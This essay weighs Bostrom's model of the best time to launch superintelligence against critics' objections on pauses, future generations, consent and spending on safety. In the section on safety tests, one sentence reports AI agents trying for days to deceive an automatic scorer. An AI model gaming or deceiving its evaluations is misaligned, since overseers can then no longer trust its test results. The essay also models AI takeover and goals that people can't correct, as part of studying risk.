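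The death rate in Bostrom's model greatly affects when it is best to launch. To give people an average of 40 more years with a constant yearly risk of death, he has to set that risk at 1/40, or 2.5%. The real rate is 0.76%, less than a third of this, because most people alive today are not old. If the risk of catastrophe from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its level each year, the best time to launch in his model is after about eight months. Using the real death rate in the same formula gives about 11 years. The true answer would be somewhat less than 11 years, since the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, but still far more than eight months. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on his exact numbers, and in this case most of the urgency comes from the simplifying assumption of a constant death rate.

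His other assumptions can matter as much. The next table gives the delays he finds best when the risk starts at 50%. Each row after the first adds one assumption to those above it.

| Assumption | Risk falls by 1% of its level a year | Risk falls by 10% of its level a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | launch at once | 9.4 years |
| Each later year counts 3% less | 29.1 years | 11.3 years |
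| Life after the launch is twice as good | launch at once | 6.7 years |
| Extra years matter less in a longer life | 4.4 years | 8.4 years |

When safety progress is slow, how we value distant years can change the model's launch date by almost three decades. With all four assumptions and the faster progress, there is still a 20.6% chance at launch that everyone will die.

In the basic version of the model, the best time to launch is when the risk falls to a certain level, so people who ran the model again after a year of progress would find they had less time left to wait. One commenter thought the model would postpone the launch forever, because people running it again next year would have the same reasons to wait. That would be true if the risk never changed. Bostrom worries, though, that real decision-makers might say "not today" each time the date arrived.

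### A brief pause before deployment

The pace of safety work may vary. Researchers now must study weaker systems and guess which findings will apply to superintelligence. Once an advanced system exists, they could test it directly, restrict its abilities and perhaps use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress then, followed by diminishing returns. He summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developers should reach the capability quickly and then be ready to pause before full deployment.

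In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 3.6 months, 25% for the next year and 5% for the five years after that. A risk of 20% would then drop to about 14% within 3.6 months and to 10.5% a year later. Another year would lower it by only about half a percentage point, so the model ends the pause after 1.3 years. The result would be the same with a death rate of 0.76% instead of the exaggerated one, since half a point is still too little to justify waiting another year.

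The result depends on the assumed burst of progress and how soon it ends. If researchers could keep cutting the risk by a quarter each year, the next year would remove 2.6 percentage points, and a longer pause would be worthwhile even at Bostrom's higher death rate. Nobody knows which pattern is realistic. Another version of the model adds safety tests, so that developers launch early after good results and wait longer after bad ones. Such a plan makes sense only if the tests are hard to fool, and OpenAI's agents spent days in July 2026 trying to deceive an automatic scorer.

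Bostrom also lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong, including secret projects in countries that ignore the agreement, a military exemption that moves the work into weapons programs, and a temporary ban that becomes permanent. Computer hardware might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances dangerously fast once it ends. He thinks the least troublesome pause is one in which a leading company uses its lead over competitors to take extra precautions. But such a pause ends when a competitor catches up, and he estimates that any current lead is only a few months. A pause of 1.3 years would therefore probably need cooperation between companies or governments.

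### Future generations

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the push to accelerate AI "abhorrent" under present circumstances. He counts Bostrom among the people who have most influenced his thinking about AI. His main objection is that Bostrom's model ignores everyone not yet born, although Bostrom's earlier work helped make future generations central to the study of extinction. In 2003 Bostrom argued that even a very long delay in technological progress could be justified if it made extinction less likely.

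Ordinary deaths during a delay matter less if future people count, because new generations replace the people who die. The main danger of waiting is then that something else destroys humanity first. Suppose the other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year and a successful superintelligence would end them. To someone who cares only about humanity's survival, waiting a year is worthwhile if it cuts a 20% AI risk by more than 0.08 percentage points. That is about an eighth of the reduction needed when only living people count.

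A smaller concession to future people also lengthens the best delay considerably. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recalculated the delays for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay rises from eight months to 11 years. Under the model's assumptions, those people could still expect to live about 1,000 years.

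In reply to similar critics, Bostrom says he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole of ethics. He treats it as one member of a "moral parliament", in which several ethical theories each have some influence, and thinks it's useful to work out what each implies. He adds that governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever exist, and he takes their large debts as a sign of this.

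His critics reply that living people care about what happens after they die. One asks how a politician would react if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily to the end of their lives. Most politicians would surely call it a disaster, though it would shorten nobody's life. A commenter on the other side cites a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked in the plainest way did not find human extinction uniquely bad. People can care about humanity's future without giving it overwhelming weight, and even moderate concern makes the best delay much longer.

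### Consent

Häggström also objects that the model measures years of well-being and largely ignores what people want. He guesses that the average person would refuse a life of 1,000 years if it came with even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. Nobody seems to have tested this. Before anyone built superintelligence, he would require informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population, but not from everyone, because that would amount to a ban.

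A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that a patient's own wishes should decide whether surgery goes ahead. Bostrom agreed that the patient should make the final decision but said that somebody can still analyze the options first. That justifies the calculation, but the comparison with surgery fails on this point, because a patient can refuse an operation, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone, including people who had said no. A ban would also bind people who disagreed with it, such as a dying patient who would gladly take the risk, so a vote could settle who decides but couldn't give both groups what they want.

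### Who would live longer

In the model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, everyone who survives the launch lives longer. One objection is that only billionaires might get the life-extending treatment. If 3,000 people lived for 1,400 years and everyone else still had 40, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours, and the highest risk worth taking would fall from 97% to about 0.001%. This seems unlikely, since many medicines become cheap with time, but the treatment would have to reach most people for the 97% figure to apply. Bostrom discusses differences in age and health but leaves aside which countries or individuals would gain most.

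Another commenter pointed out that some outcomes are worse than death. A small group might control a superintelligence and use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If 1,400 years of servitude were as bad as 1,400 years of good life would be good, a 10% chance of servitude would cancel out a 10% chance of success. The basic model has no outcome worse than immediate death, so it can't represent this risk.

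### Medical progress without superintelligence

Doctors might also learn to slow aging without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that this would justify a much longer delay in developing it. He writes that if people became confident that aging would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years, because most people alive today would live to benefit. About as many people would die during that wait as would die in less than ten years at current rates.

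Bostrom also models a sudden fall in the death rate to 1/1,400 a year. In a version that values distant years fairly highly, the best pause for a 20% risk becomes about five years. But he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, as a commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained. The omission matters because that likelihood affects both sides of the comparison. Somebody who thinks medicine has a good chance of defeating aging by 2060 would expect to lose much less by waiting than Bostrom's 40 years implies.

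Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He sees that possibility as another reason to put any pause as late as possible. A ban limited to superintelligence would also hold back medicine less than a ban on all advanced AI, because researchers could keep using narrower systems to look for drugs.

### Growth and the value of survival

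In a 2024 paper, the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much risk faster growth alone could justify. He imagined that AI raised growth to 10% a year but carried a one-time risk of killing everyone. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) recalls the surprising result that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI also makes people live longer.

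A simple calculation shows why longer lives matter so much. Write c for a person's consumption as a multiple of today's, and u(c) for the value of a year of life at that level. Assume that a year of life is now worth about five times a year's consumption, close to a recent estimate for the United States. Two formulas that fit this assumption are

u(c) = 6 − 1/c and u(c) = 5 + ln c.

Both formulas value a year of life at 5 today. Under the first, wealth can never raise that value above 6, so it would justify a one-time risk of death of at most 1 − 5/6, or about 17%. The second has no upper limit, so a person who became about 150 times richer would value each year twice as much and might accept a 50% risk. But under both formulas, doubling the number of years doubles their total value, if every year counts equally. Bostrom's high thresholds therefore don't require people to value enormous wealth.

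Growiec and Prettner reach a more cautious conclusion than Bostrom because they mainly weigh growth against extinction. They imagine a benevolent planner choosing for all of humanity. If the risk of extinction can't be removed entirely, the planner may prefer not to develop transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. The planner may choose to develop it if the value of consumption has no upper limit, as in the second formula, but would still pay a great deal to make it safer.

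Their p(doom) combines four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over the main decisions (p₂), that its goals are wrong from the start (p₃), and that goals which start out right later go wrong and people can't correct them (p₄). It is

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If all four probabilities are 50%, p(doom) is about 19%. If transformative AI is certain to arrive, but the other three probabilities are 30%, 30% and 50%, p(doom) is about 20%. The two results are nearly the same, but the first scenario has a 50% chance of never getting transformative AI, while the second has a 70% chance of getting it and keeping people in charge. Growiec and Prettner stress that their inputs are only illustrative.

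In their analysis, explosive growth requires AI to take over, because slow human decisions would hold the economy back. People could avoid that danger by staying in charge and accepting a smaller increase in growth. A simple choice between building AI and banning it leaves out this middle course. But competition might make it hard to maintain, since companies that handed decisions to AI would outperform those that didn't.

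### Whether faster progress is safer

Delay could also increase the risk of extinction if humanity is already living through a dangerous period. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study this possibility using the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time. Suppose the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. If δ(A) is the hazard at technology level A, and v(A) is the speed at which technology passes through that level, the total accumulated risk is

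X = ∫ δ(A) ÷ v(A) dA,

and the chance of survival is e⁻ˣ, where x in the exponent stands for X. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level and so halves X.

If the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.1%, the total risk over a century is about 9.5%. If people could make the same progress in 50 years and then be safe, the total risk would be about 4.9%. If they stopped halfway and the yearly risk continued, catastrophe would eventually become almost certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that richer societies can afford to give up more consumption for safety, so growth may also bring stricter precautions. In their example, jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of long-run survival by 0.7 percentage points, from about 65%.

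The argument changes if the danger comes from inventing things rather than from having them. Ten inventions that each carry a 1% risk have a combined risk of about 9.6%, whether they take ten years or a hundred. Stopping before the last one would avoid its risk, but slowing down would reduce the total only if rushing makes each invention more dangerous.

Superintelligence seems closer to this last case, because safety researchers may need time before the launch. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's most encouraging results also assume that all technologies speed up together and that governments respond well to danger. In one of their examples, safety improves on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology speeds up, and the chance of long-run survival falls to zero. A race to build superintelligence before alignment research is ready would resemble that example. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that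 their argument is not a case against regulating risky technologies.

### Paying for safety

Spending more on safety might reduce the risk without delaying the benefits. Jones assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and asks how much the United States should spend to make it less dangerous. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US economic output per person of about $85,000.

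The best amount to spend also depends on how much safety the money would buy. In Jones's main example, there is a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, and spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's output would remove half of that removable part. On these assumptions, the country should spend 15.8% of its output each year for ten years, or roughly $4.6 trillion annually, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones gives no value to future generations in this calculation. If he counts future people equal in number to those now alive, the recommended share rises to 29.5%.

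Jones then ran 10 million simulations with a range of assumptions, including risks from zero to 2%. The average best amount was 8.1% of output, and about two thirds of the simulations recommended at least 1%. A third recommended nothing, either because the risk was very small or because money did little to reduce it. Zero is the best amount in his model when, approximately,

effectiveness × years × value of removing the risk < 1.

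Effectiveness here is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's output would eliminate, and the last term measures the value in years of output. In the main example, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If spending a year's output eliminated only a tenth of the removable risk, the product would be 0.6 and the best amount to spend would be zero. Nobody has measured how effective such spending would be, so a government might do best to start with a smaller program to try to measure this.
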